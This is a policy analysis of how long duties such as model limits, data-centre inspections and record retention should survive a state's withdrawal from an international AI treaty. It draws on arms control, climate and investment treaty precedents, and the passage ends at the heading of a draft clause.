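Years can pass before an arms control breach is raised or admitted. American officials dated the first tests of the missile that ended the INF Treaty to the late 2000s and raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, about five years later. The Soviet biological weapons programme violated a convention that had been in force since 1975, and Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's admission of it in 1992. An AI breach might surface sooner, since a large training run involves many employees and the resulting model may appear in public.

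Suppose that a hidden breach has the same chance of being discovered each year, and that discovery takes *L* years on average. The share of breaches discovered within *T* years is then 1 − e^(−*T*/*L*). To catch 80 per cent of breaches, the withdrawing state would have to keep its records for 4.8 years if the average were three years, and for 8 years if it were five. Catching 90 per cent would take 6.9 or 11.5 years respectively. Each additional percentage point adds more time than the last, so 80 per cent is a reasonable target.

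Verifiers would also need about a year to request the files, repeat parts of the training and settle any dispute. That gives a term of six to nine years, similar to the five to ten years in many domestic record-keeping rules. The term should run from exit because a state could commit a breach on its last day as a member. For the same reason, it should cover compute logs as well as records of finished models.

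States can accept a long term more easily for records than for inspections, partly because the secrets in the records lose value as algorithms improve. The intermediate weights of a model from 2030 might be among a state's most sensitive files when it withdrew, but would be of little interest to spies by 2036.

How long verifiers need access depends on the inspections and records they need it for, so it does not need to be calculated separately. Verifiers should be able to enter declared data centres for as long as inspections last. After that, they would need entry only to examine particular records they had requested in writing.

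### Staggered terms in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six world powers in 2015 shows how one agreement can set different lengths for different restrictions. Iran agreed to operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 10 years. For 15 years, it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. International inspectors would monitor its production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25.

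Under the nuclear deal with Iran, limits on what the country could do with its equipment ended first, and monitoring of the supplies it would need for a secret programme lasted longest. An AI agreement could follow a similar order, with limits on models ending first and the duty to keep records ending last. But as under the INF Treaty, Iran had these duties only while it took part in the deal.

Opponents heavily criticised the staggered dates, saying that Iran could obey the rules until they expired and then lawfully expand its programme. Barack Obama, who defended the deal, acknowledged in April 2015 that by the thirteenth year Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. Supporters replied that a decade or more of delay was worth having, and that inspections would continue under other agreements.

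The deal broke down before most of the dates arrived. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore United Nations sanctions, three weeks before the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal was due to expire. The deal is a good model for writing staggered terms, but it provides little evidence that states will observe them to the end.

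### Fixed, declining, reviewable and event-based endings

A fixed ending, such as the 13 years of INF inspections, is the easiest to verify because it depends only on the date. Finke rates fixed limits poorly on accuracy, which is how well the end of a restriction matches the end of the risk. He also warns that AI developers who expect a restriction to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare. A state that has withdrawn could likewise store new chips until the last inspection and install them the next day.

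If a duty is reduced in stages, its last day matters less. Inspectors might visit declared data centres three times in the first year after exit, twice in the second and once in the third, roughly in line with the falling share of chips they could count. After one year, the leaver could regain the right to train a covered model further, but it would remain barred from releasing the model's weights for another year or two. The leaver would then gain something from each year of compliance. But the other members would have to accept weaker checks while the leaver's capacity was growing.

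Regular reviews suit the limits on models best, because nobody can know *a* when the agreement is signed. Suppose a ban on release has a term of 2.7 years, based on *C*/*K* = 20 and *a* = 3. If a review after one year found that *a* was really 6, the correct term would be 1.7 years and the ban would have eight months left. The withdrawing state would need a say in choosing the reviewers, since it would no longer have a vote in the agreement's institutions. It would also need a guarantee that a review could never lengthen its duties.

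Ending a duty when a specified event happens follows the risk most closely, if the parties can agree on whether the event has happened. The limit on a covered model could end when another developer released an equally capable one. That developer would need to have no link to the withdrawing state, which could otherwise arrange the release to end the limit. Finke notes a similar weakness in ending an agreement only if no AI accidents occur, because anyone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause one. Inspection could end once the withdrawing state had scrapped its declared chips in front of verifiers, but moving them to another site should not count.

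The Iran deal combined a fixed end date with an event that could end restrictions sooner. The remaining UN restrictions on Iran's missile activities were to end after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency never reached that conclusion, and the restrictions expired in October 2023. The fixed date meant that Iran did not have to wait indefinitely for a favourable finding, but it did not stop European governments from keeping their own missile sanctions, which they justified by saying that Iran had broken the deal.

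The same combination would work for an AI agreement. Each duty would have a maximum length that the leaver knew before it joined, and a review or a specified event could end the duty sooner. A maximum of 20 years, as in the Energy Charter Treaty, would be hard to justify for any of the four. The lengths below are illustrative, and all run from the day the withdrawal takes effect:

| Duty | Illustrative length | Main assumptions | What could end it sooner |
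|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on using or further training covered models | 1–2 years | *C*/*K* = 10; *a* between 3 and 16 | A review that finds faster progress; an equal model from an unrelated developer |
| Ban on releasing or transferring covered models | 1–3 years | *C*/*K* = 20; *a* between 3 and 16 | The same review or event |
| Inspection of declared data centres, if the leaver can get new chips | 2–3 years | 9% of chips fail each year; total computing power grows 2.5-fold | Proof that declared chips are below 10% of the total; verified scrapping |
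| Inspection of declared data centres, if it can't | Up to 5 years | 9% of chips fail each year, with no replacements | Verified scrapping |
| Retention of training records and compute logs | 6–9 years | Breaches take 3–5 years on average to surface; 80% target; one year to investigate | Completed checks that both sides accept |
| Verifier access to data centres | Same as inspection | Visits become less frequent each year | The end of inspection |
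| Verifier access to records | Same as retention | Written requests for particular files | The end of retention |

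## How surviving duties affect when states leave and whether they join

Surviving duties influence governments long before they leave. A member can estimate how burdensome leaving would be, which depends partly on what it does as a member. Each exempted model it trains and each data centre it declares adds to the burden, because after it leaves it must limit the model's use and let inspectors into the data centre.

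Suppose a government is considering an exempted medical model and expects that limits on the model would cost it $1 billion if it left soon after training. The expected cost would be $300 million for a government that sees a 30 per cent chance of leaving, but only $20 million for one that sees a 2 per cent chance. The clause therefore has the highest expected cost for members already unsure about staying. They could avoid the cost by leaving before the training run, postponing the run until after they leave, or keeping chips and sites off the register.

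A state that postponed a large run until after exit would carry it out when nobody could supervise it, though the other members might welcome the delay at first because the agreement exists to limit such runs. Hiding a data centre is a breach, but a member could lawfully delay opening one or rent chips in a country outside the agreement. The closing inventory would include the unfinished site, but it would include rented chips only if the agreement required members to report them.

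The burden of leaving eventually stops growing, because a limit on a model may lose its purpose after about two years. A state that trains one exempted model a year would then have about two models whose limits still mattered, whether it had been a member for three years or ten. A state is therefore most tempted to leave in its first years of membership and just before an unusually valuable training run.

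### A training run planned for July

Suppose on 1 January 2030 a member plans to start a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft, on 1 July. The survival clause covers any run of that size that begins before the state leaves. With four months' notice, the period Finke recommends, the state could give notice at once, leave on 1 May and start the run on 1 July as planned, when neither the cap nor the survival clause would apply.

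With twelve months' notice, the state would still be a member on 1 July. If it started the run then, it would need an exemption, and the clause would cover the model. To avoid both, it would have to delay the run until it left on 1 January 2031.

A notice period delays a state only for as long as it runs past the state's planned start. Six months' notice would matter a great deal between the leading states, because Finke puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. It would matter less to a state that still had to build its data centre. If construction took a year, the state could give twelve months' notice when work began and be free to train when it finished, so that much notice mainly delays states that already have the chips.

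One proposal is to change the rule to cover only runs that began before the state gave notice. If the state got an exemption, it could then train a model in July and owe nothing on it after exit. That might be better than an unsupervised run in January, but the technical body would have little reason to grant an exemption to a state that was about to leave. A member could also give notice before every important run and revoke it afterwards, so revoking notice would have to bring the model back under the clause.

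Another option is to freeze new large training runs during the notice period, which would stop a state from spending its last months of membership training on shared chips. The freeze would also make giving notice more burdensome. If it applied to every run above 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, the state would lose a year of ordinary training. It would probably hide its intention to leave until it had finished its runs. A freeze limited to runs that would produce covered models would do less harm.

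The parties could also keep the surviving duties from growing with the number of sites and models a state has. Verifiers might make six data-centre visits a year however many sites the state had declared, and the limits might apply only to its three largest covered models. Building another site would then not make leaving more burdensome. But verifiers would check the states with the most sites least thoroughly. If they visited six of a state's ten sites in a year, chosen at random, they would have a 40 per cent chance of missing a site that the state had emptied.

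None of these changes affects the state with four months' notice, because its July run starts after exit. The clause could cover that run if it applied to any run begun within twelve months of the notice, even after exit. But it would then restrict a model that the state had trained entirely after leaving the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with letting the training cap end.

A state also has a reason to withdraw first if it suspects a rival of planning to leave, because a state that gives notice a month earlier is free to train a month sooner. The agreement could remove this advantage by letting any member that gives notice within 30 days of the first state leave on the same day as that state. However, one departure could then more easily turn into several.

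### Leaving Kyoto and Paris

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, shortly before the final check on whether it had met its target. It had agreed to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level, and they were well above that. Canada could have given notice from February 2008 but waited until December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the five-year period ended.

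The remaining parties had until November 2015 to cover any excess emissions, for example by buying credits from other countries. A party that still fell short would lose the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, from its allowance for the next period. Canada had left before these rules could apply to it. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in and meeting the target would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

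Canada gave notice about two weeks before the deadline for leaving before the period ended. The government may have been trying to avoid the final accounts, but domestic politics could also explain the timing. The governing Conservatives had long opposed the protocol and had won a parliamentary majority only that May.

Canada's case shows why penalties should not depend on a calculation made after a state can leave. In an AI agreement, a forbidden run would immediately create an accrued obligation, but the procedure for investigating the run should also continue after the state withdraws. A state could not then gain by leaving just before verifiers finished the investigation.

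The Paris Agreement of 2015 has the same withdrawal periods as Kyoto. Under Article 28, a party can give notice only after the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice arrives, or later if the party chooses. The United States has used the article twice:

| Withdrawal | Announced | Notice received | Took effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
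| Canada from Kyoto | 12 December 2011 | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 | 12 months |
| United States from Paris, first time | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 41 months |
| United States from Paris, second time | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 12 months |

The Paris Agreement's three-year waiting period explains why the first American withdrawal took longer than the second. It delayed the first until the day after the 2020 presidential election, and the new administration rejoined 107 days later. By 2025 the waiting period had run out, so the United States only had to give a year's notice. The first case does not show that waiting periods secure compliance, because Donald Trump said in his 2017 announcement that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that day, more than three years before it formally left.

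The draft Paris Agreement let a withdrawal take effect a year after notice. AILAC, a group of Latin American countries, proposed that it take effect only once the party's current emissions commitment had expired and the party had met all its duties under that commitment. The adopted text kept the one-year rule.

Under AILAC's wording, the first American withdrawal notice, given in 2019, would probably not have taken effect for at least five years, because the United States had pledged to reduce its emissions by 2025. The wording also left unclear whether a state that missed its target could ever count as having discharged its duties and so be able to leave. Governments that foresaw this would have had a reason to make easier or shorter pledges.

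A narrower version could work in an AI agreement. Withdrawal would take effect only after the state had submitted its closing inventory and verifiers had finished the baseline inspection. A government eager to leave would then have a reason to cooperate quickly. To stop the other members from prolonging the inspection, the agreement could set a final date, perhaps 18 months after notice, when the state would leave regardless. However, a state with a lot to hide might wait for that date instead of cooperating.

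### What research on exit clauses can show

Notice periods and waiting periods seem to serve different purposes. In a random sample of 142 treaties, Koremenos and Nau (2010, *Exit, No Exit*) found longer notice periods in treaties that deal with an enforcement problem, where each state would gain by breaking the rules while the others kept them. They found longer waiting periods in treaties that deal with a commitment problem, where a government wants to protect a policy from its own later temptations or from its successors.

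An AI agreement would face both problems. Each member would be tempted to train a larger model than its rivals, and a new government might reject limits that the previous one had accepted. If the agreement followed the treaties in the sample, it would have both a long notice period and a waiting period. Finke's four-month notice period is shorter because he was mainly worried about a state outside the agreement catching up. A waiting period would make that worry worse, since members could not respond by leaving until it ended.

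These findings describe what negotiators wrote and do not show that longer periods keep states from leaving. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, also notes that most treaties in the sample were bilateral. Such a treaty ends for both parties when one leaves, so neither stays bound after the other has left. Most of the security agreements in the sample had no exit clause, so Finke's comparison of his four months with the study's notice periods probably has little relevance to arms control. A sample of existing treaties also excludes failed negotiations, including any that failed because the treaty would have been too hard to leave.

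The notice period is only part of the time a departing state remains bound. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, point out that agreements differ in how long a state must wait after deciding to withdraw before it is legally free. In an AI agreement, twelve months' notice followed by three years of surviving duties would bind a state for four years, and so would four months' notice followed by three years and eight months of surviving duties. But the state could start training above the cap eight months sooner with the shorter notice.

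### States that refuse to join

Making exit harder can deter states from joining a treaty, but it discourages members from leaving once the treaty is in force. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) explains that an easy exit works like insurance. More states join, and they may accept deeper obligations, because they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But members may then leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others will invest less in a treaty they expect to fall apart. A strict exit clause discourages such departures and keeps out states that are not serious about complying, but one that is too strict may prevent states from agreeing to a treaty at all.

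Keeping out half-hearted states could ruin an AI agreement, because one of them might own a large share of the world's chips. Keeping such states out does little harm when their membership would add little.

A survival clause could also persuade some states to join. Each member would accept duties that continue after it leaves, but every other member would owe it the same duties. A government would gain from this if it thought its rivals were more likely to leave than it was. It could also keep its own training within the cap for longer, because inspectors would still give some warning after a rival left. Governments that expect to leave first have the most to lose, and their membership may matter most.

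The agreement could offer a trial period to attract hesitant governments. A state that left within its first year would have only one surviving duty, to keep its training records. This would also weaken the incentive to leave early, but only until the year was nearly over, when some members might leave to avoid the full set of surviving duties. A state could abuse the trial by joining for a few months to learn about its rivals' data centres, so new members should get no access to shared chips or confidential inspection reports until the trial is over.

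An escape clause, which lets a member suspend some of its duties for a time without leaving, can also reassure states that worry about surviving duties. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found escape clauses in 19 per cent of the agreements in her sample, compared with 70 per cent that had withdrawal clauses. Under an AI agreement with an escape clause, a member that feared a state outside the agreement could suspend the training cap for six months while inspections continued. It would have less reason to leave, so it would worry less about duties that last long after withdrawal.

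Escape clauses suit trade better than AI. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed world trade before 1995, and states used its main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Helfer. A government can remove an emergency tariff when the emergency ends, but a model trained during a six-month suspension would still exist afterwards. The clause would have to treat every such model as covered by the agreement, which would remove part of the reassurance the clause was meant to give.

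### States that join late

A survival clause gives a state a reason to train its most valuable models before it joins, because models it finishes beforehand fall outside the clause. Governments could rush to complete large training runs while the agreement is still being negotiated. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before ratifying it. A very large run between signing and ratification might breach this duty, but a state that delayed signing would not be bound by it.

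The parties could instead choose one date for everyone, such as the day the agreement opened for signature, and cover large models trained after it, regardless of when the state that owns them joined. States would then gain no advantage by waiting to join. But a state that hesitated for three years would have to list three years of models on joining, which would discourage late applicants whose membership would still be useful.

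A state could also leave, train a model above the agreement's compute cap and rejoin. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days after its first withdrawal. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 370 times the cap in the MIRI draft. The agreement should therefore cover models that a returning member trained while outside it. This rule would make rejoining less attractive, so the agreement might let the state keep using those models under supervision but not release them.

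Past departures suggest that an AI agreement should let former members return. Helfer describes several states that left international organisations whose founding treaties did not mention withdrawal. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them returned within a few years, and many paid part of the dues they had missed. States returning to an AI agreement could similarly supply compute logs for the time they were away, although verifiers would find it hard to check logs from sites they had not monitored.

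### States that cheat from inside

A government that wants to train a forbidden model can announce its withdrawal or break the rules in secret. Helfer asks why any state would withdraw openly if it could cheat with little risk of discovery. Part of his answer is that withdrawal is lawful. A state that leaves properly cannot face penalties under the treaty for what it does afterwards, and it usually damages its reputation less than a state caught cheating. A survival clause makes withdrawal less attractive because it brings inspectors and creates new duties that the state could be accused of breaking.

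Suppose a government believes it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught cheating, and that being caught would be as bad for it as ten years of inspections after exit. The expected penalty for cheating is then equivalent to two years of inspections. The government would do better to cheat if leaving would bring more than two years of inspections, and to leave openly if it would bring fewer. This comparison favours cheating too much because it assumes that both options are equally useful. A state that cheats can train only on the chips it can hide, whereas it could use all of them if it left.

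The simplest remedy is to keep checks after exit clearly lighter than those during membership. A state that was already hiding something would then face less scrutiny by leaving than by staying. But lighter checks give the remaining members less warning, so they would depend more on satellites and intelligence.

The closing inventory may lead a member that has already cheated to stay in the agreement, because leaving would prompt a full count of its chips. The other members could reduce this risk by requiring every member to complete the same inventory and baseline inspection each year, so that leaving brought no additional search. This would cost much more, and governments that disliked intrusive inspections would be less willing to join.

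A more modest option is to reduce the penalty for breaches that a state reveals in its closing inventory. The other members would at least learn about the hidden chips or models before it left. If the reduction were large, a government could plan to cheat, leave and confess, so any model it revealed should become a covered model that the state could not keep using freely.

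## What energy and investment treaties show about deterring exit

No government has yet had to decide whether to leave an AI agreement, so the best evidence on whether surviving obligations would deter withdrawal comes from investment treaties. Most of these treaties have a survival clause, and states have left hundreds of them. The Energy Charter Treaty is the strongest test because its clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, twice the most common period. Twelve states and the European Union had still left it by August 2026.

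### Departures from the Energy Charter Treaty

Most of the dates below come from Overheid.nl's *The Energy Charter Treaty*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Party | Notice | Exit took effect | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 31 December 2014 | 1 January 2016 | Saving the membership fee |
| France | 7 December 2022 | 8 December 2023 | Climate goals; reform too weak |
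| Germany | 19 December 2022 | 20 December 2023 | Climate goals; reform too weak |
| Poland | 28 December 2022 | 29 December 2023 | Conflict between the treaty's arbitration and EU law |
| Luxembourg | 16 June 2023 | 17 June 2024 | Climate goals |
| Slovenia | 13 October 2023 | 14 October 2024 | Climate goals |
| Portugal | 1 February 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Climate goals |
| Spain | 16 April 2024 | 17 April 2025 | Climate goals |
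| United Kingdom | 26 April 2024 | 27 April 2025 | Failed reform; climate goals |
| Netherlands | 27 June 2024 | 28 June 2025 | Climate goals |
| European Union | 27 June 2024 | 28 June 2025 | Conflict with its climate and energy goals |
| Denmark | 3 September 2024 | 4 September 2025 | Climate goals |

The treaty's members had tried to reform it first. Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT?* attributes several of the withdrawals, including Britain's, to slow talks that began in 2017. France and Germany decided that even the agreed changes would not let them meet their climate targets, according to bb.lv's *Латвия выходит из договора, который защищал энергетических инвесторов* (2026).

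Lithuania left the Energy Charter Treaty on 8 August 2026, a year after giving notice. Between March and October 2026, the Energy Charter Secretariat received withdrawal notices from Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden. Iceland wanted to align its treaties with its 2030 climate goals, according to IISD's *Climate Commitments Drive Iceland’s Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). In November, Finland's government asked its parliament for permission to leave. By then the treaty had 41 member states, down from more than 50, and seven of them had given notice, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes Withdrawal From The Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

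Some of the states that left later had little choice. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on 16 Member States to withdraw* (2026) reported that the Commission sent formal legal notices in January 2026 to the 16 EU members still in the treaty. Latvia had considered staying in a reformed version, but its parliament voted in October to leave.

No party left between January 2016 and December 2023, and a dozen left in the next three years. The survival clause stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference. The reasons for leaving had changed. Governments had adopted stricter climate targets, the EU's highest court had ruled against arbitration between EU members, and the reform had disappointed several of them. The clause may have made governments more reluctant to leave, but these pressures outweighed it.

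The European Commission used the clause as an argument for staying. While France and Germany were deciding whether to leave, a spokesperson warned that countries that left could still be sued for two decades, according to e-mc2.gr's *EU tries to stop energy treaty exit stampede*. The reformed treaty would have ended protection for most existing fossil fuel investments in the EU after about ten years, so a state that mainly wanted to escape claims over those investments could have done better by staying and ratifying the reform. France and Germany left anyway, perhaps because they doubted that the reform would take effect.

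The survival clause was also a weak deterrent because a state owed existing investors the same protection whether it stayed or left. Suppose a government expects €300 million in claims over 20 years from existing investments, and another €100 million from future investments if it remains a member. Leaving would save it €400 million without the clause, but only €100 million with it. The clause would therefore change the government's decision only if leaving also cost it between €100 million and €400 million in other ways, such as lost investment.

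### Mass terminations of bilateral treaties

States have also ended many bilateral investment treaties. *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025), from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), counts at least 592 agreements terminated by the end of 2024, about 70 per cent of them in the previous decade. The count includes some wider economic agreements, but most investment agreements are bilateral treaties. The survival clause lasts ten years in 56 per cent of the treaties UNCTAD has mapped and fifteen years in another 20 per cent, according to IISD's guide *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020).

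Of the agreements that states ended without a replacement, 43 per cent ended because one party withdrew alone. Four countries are well known for doing this on a large scale:

- Ecuador ended a group of treaties in 2008, mostly with countries whose companies had invested little there, and the rest of its treaties in 2017.
- South Africa began ending its treaties with European countries in 2012, after Italian mining investors had challenged its policies to reduce racial inequality in business. It replaced them with a domestic investment law.
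- Indonesia announced in 2014 that it would end its treaties, of which it had more than 60, and negotiate new ones. It has since ended dozens.
- India sent notices to about 60 partners from 2016, after losing one arbitration and facing several more. It offered to negotiate new treaties on terms that gave governments more freedom.

All four governments had faced investor claims, so they probably knew what they would still owe after leaving. The order in which Ecuador ended its treaties suggests that this remaining liability may have mattered, because the country started with treaties under which it could expect few claims. But ending those treaties was also least likely to upset an important partner.

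### What happened after states left

Italy's case shows that a survival clause can give an investor a remedy even if it does not stop the state from leaving or from changing its policy afterwards. In 2014 Rockhopper, a British oil company, bought the firm developing Ombrina Mare, an oil field off Italy's Adriatic coast. That December, Italy gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A year later its parliament banned new drilling near the coast. On 29 January 2016, four weeks after the withdrawal took effect, the government refused Rockhopper a production licence.

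Rockhopper began arbitration in 2017 at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes (ICSID). In August 2022 the tribunal found that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the investment. It awarded the company €190 million plus interest, according to CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), a statement from a network of climate campaigners. At Italy's request, an ICSID committee annulled the whole award in June 2025 because one of the three arbitrators had failed to disclose past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. The committee did not decide whether the refusal had broken the treaty. ICSID's rules let an investor take an annulled case to a new tribunal, and Rockhopper said it would do so.

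The claim still had no final result eight years after it began. Inspections of declared data centres might last only two or three years after a state leaves an AI agreement, so the agreement could not rely on arbitration this slow to enforce them.

Russia left the Energy Charter Treaty without ratifying it. It signed in 1994 and applied the treaty provisionally, accepting its obligations before ratification. In August 2009 it announced that it would not become a party. *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) gives 19 October as the date its provisional application ended, while the Dutch database gives 18 October. A separate provision protects investments made in a country during provisional application for 20 years after that application ends, in Russia's case until October 2029.

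When Russia left the treaty, the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up, were already pursuing claims against it. Weeks later, in November 2009, their tribunal ruled that the treaty had bound Russia, and in 2014 it awarded them more than $50 billion. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025 and has not paid. This liability was an accrued obligation because the events behind the claims took place before Russia left. Continued access to arbitration mattered more for Yukos Capital, a related company, because it brought its claim in 2013, after Russia had left. It won about $5 billion, including interest, in 2021.

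States might also apply an AI agreement provisionally, since ratification can take years. Its survival clause would then need to cover states that apply the agreement but never ratify it. Otherwise, a signatory could use shared chips to train a large model and then leave with no duties concerning that model.

The end of Indonesia's treaty with Singapore was much less contentious. Indonesia let the treaty lapse in June 2016, and its ten-year survival clause took effect. *Strategized Exit* (Wu 2024) describes how Singapore's trade ministry reassured existing investors of protection until June 2026. New investors had none, which gave Singapore a reason to negotiate. The two countries signed a new treaty in 2018, with about eight years of the survival period left.

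Wu argues that ending a treaty in this way is often a bargaining move and only a partial exit. If so, a survival clause might make withdrawal easier by limiting the immediate damage to relations. Similarly, if inspections continued after a state withdrew from an AI agreement, the other members might react less severely, and a government that expected this would be more willing to leave.

Many departing states have tried to stop the survival clause from applying among themselves. Of 206 terminations by consent that UNCTAD examined, 94 per cent included a provision to neutralise the clause. In *Breaking Free*, Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues (2024) advise governments to agree such a provision when they terminate a treaty, where they can. In May 2020, 23 EU members agreed to end nearly 130 investment treaties between them, according to DLA Piper's *The Power of Sunset Clauses Put to the Test*.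 Another agreement, in force since June 2026, records the participating EU members' view that the Energy Charter Treaty's survival clause has no legal effect between them, as Mondaq's *Intra-EU Energy Arbitration After Komstroy* explains. Schaugg and Nikièma designed their model agreement so that states could join it before or after leaving the treaty. States that joined would also try to stop investors from bringing or winning claims that the agreement was meant to prevent.

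### Why these exits do not settle the question

A list of departures leaves out every state that stayed because of a survival clause. Suppose 100 states would leave their treaties if there were no survival clauses, and the clauses persuade 30 to stay. Researchers would find 70 departures and might conclude that the clauses did nothing. The other 30 would look like satisfied members, since few officials announce that they wanted to leave but decided against it.

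The number of states that stay is also hard to interpret. UNCTAD counted more than 1,000 bilateral investment treaties that one party could have ended immediately at the end of 2016. At the end of 2024, at least 2,625 investment agreements of all kinds were still in force. Survival clauses may have deterred some governments from leaving, but many probably stayed because they valued their treaties, had never faced a claim, or had not thought about leaving.

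The survival clause may also have delayed some departures from the Energy Charter Treaty, but the delays are not good evidence that it deters exit. Gas Outlook's *Future of Energy Charter Treaty uncertain* lists Belgium among the countries that said they wanted to leave, yet CAN Europe still counted Belgium as a member in May 2026. Ireland announced its exit in 2024 and took two years to give notice. Waiting does not shorten a survival period that starts on the day of exit, and domestic procedures and hopes for the reformed treaty are at least as likely to explain the delays.

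Another difficulty is that many leavers expected to owe less than the clause required. According to Mondaq, about 70 per cent of the treaty's 162 known arbitration cases by the end of 2023 were between EU parties. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that the treaty did not permit such cases. An EU member that gave notice in 2022 could therefore hope to avoid most of the claims it was likely to face, although some tribunals continued to hear them. Eleven of the twelve states that had left by August 2026 were EU members. They might have hesitated longer if they had expected the clause to apply for the full 20 years.

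Another reason Finland expects the survival clause to make little practical difference is that it has bilateral treaties offering much the same protection with all but eight of the non-EU parties. Most non-EU parties also have little or no investment in Finland, so claims from them are unlikely.

Britain is a better test because it had already left the EU and had no agreement that would cancel the 20-year clause. Its withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty shows that such a clause can fail to keep a government in a treaty even when the government doesn't expect the clause to be cancelled. But one country can't show how often this happens, and Britain may have expected few claims.

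### What a better study would compare

A better test would compare how often states leave treaties with long and short survival periods. No published study appears to have done this. Wu's unpublished draft comes closest. It uses a sample of 473 bilateral investment treaties, 160 of which were terminated unilaterally. Most have survival periods of 5 to 20 years.

Wu's main finding, about reputation, is that host countries that had risen in the World Bank's ranking of places to do business were more likely to end a treaty alone than to replace it or end it by agreement. In the simplest model, a rise of one place was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds of acting alone. Wu compares ways of ending a treaty, so the results do little to explain why other states kept theirs. The regressions cover at most 138 observations.

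The draft is also unclear about how the length of the survival period affects exit. Its abstract links unilateral termination to clauses that pose a longer threat to investment relations, but its introduction describes the effect of reputation as strongest when the clause is short. The main results table has no term for length, so it can't show whether longer clauses deter exit.

Bargaining power may explain more about exit than the length of a survival clause does. Huikuri studied 2,623 treaties from 1962 to 2019 in *Constraints and incentives in the investment regime* (2022) and found that weaker states were better able to end or renegotiate a treaty after gaining power relative to their partner. A study of survival clauses would need to separate this effect from the effect of length and account for how negotiators choose the length. If investors' home governments demand longer clauses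 from countries they consider risky, those countries may leave more often even though the clauses discourage exit.

### Private claimants and the AI comparison

Investors can enforce investment treaties themselves, but an AI agreement would have no comparable enforcers. A company that has lost money can bring a claim against the state without waiting for its own government to decide that the dispute is worth the diplomatic trouble. If it wins, it can ask courts in many countries to seize the state's commercial assets. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* counts 1,463 known cases, including 56 that investors began in 2025.

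A state would owe its duties under an AI agreement to other states, which might overlook a breach to protect a trade deal or an alliance. Those states could respond faster than a tribunal, for example by halting chip sales as soon as a former member expelled verifiers, but only if they agreed to act. Each state could also pay a deposit on joining to cover the cost of later visits, and forfeit the money if it expelled verifiers. An independent body could hold the deposits so that the other members would not have to sue for them.

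Another difference suggests that surviving AI duties would deter withdrawal less. States often leave investment treaties to escape investors' claims, and the survival clause preserves those claims after withdrawal. A state would probably leave an AI agreement to escape the training cap, which would end at exit. If states leave even when the clause preserves the obligation they object to, a clause that preserves only lesser obligations seems unlikely to keep them in.

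Inspection after withdrawal can reduce what a state gains by leaving, which investment protection does not do. A state that hoped to move ahead of its rivals unseen would have to let them watch its preparations. An investment clause makes a state's actions after withdrawal more expensive, but the state can still achieve its aim. Italy, for example, kept its drilling ban throughout the Rockhopper case.

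Suppose a government values a large training run at $10 billion if its rivals learn of it too late to respond, but at only $4 billion if inspections give them several months' warning. Leaving the agreement would cost it $6 billion in lost trade. Without inspections, it would gain $4 billion by leaving. With them, it would lose $2 billion, which would deter it from leaving. If the agreement instead let others claim $3 billion in compensation, the government would still gain $1 billion by leaving, so the compensation would not deter it.

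The advantage is smaller in practice, because a state that withdraws openly has already warned its rivals. They would learn more from inspections about the scale and timing of its preparations, but the state could build new data centres that verifiers had no right to enter, or expel the verifiers and regain some secrecy. A government that left to catch up with a state outside the agreement might not need secrecy.

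### How far each reading holds

There is fairly good evidence that survival clauses soften the consequences of exit, at least for investment. Singapore's investors kept their protection while the two governments negotiated, and Rockhopper and Yukos Capital could bring claims after Italy and Russia had left. The protection was imperfect, since Rockhopper lost its award and a state may not pay even after a final judgment. An AI agreement would probably achieve less unless its members were willing to act when a former member refused access, because no private company would act in their place.

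The evidence for deterrence is much weaker. The Energy Charter withdrawals show that determined states may leave despite a long survival clause, but they don't show that such a clause never changes a decision. It probably matters most to governments that are nearly undecided, and existing research doesn't show how many there are. Inspection might deter a few more states by reducing what they could gain from surprise, but this is an inference from their incentives that no treaty has tested.

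Negotiators should therefore include a surviving duty only if it would still be useful after a state had left. The duty might also persuade a hesitant government to stay, but the other members should not relax their preparations for a withdrawal in the hope that it will.

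## A worked draft of the clause

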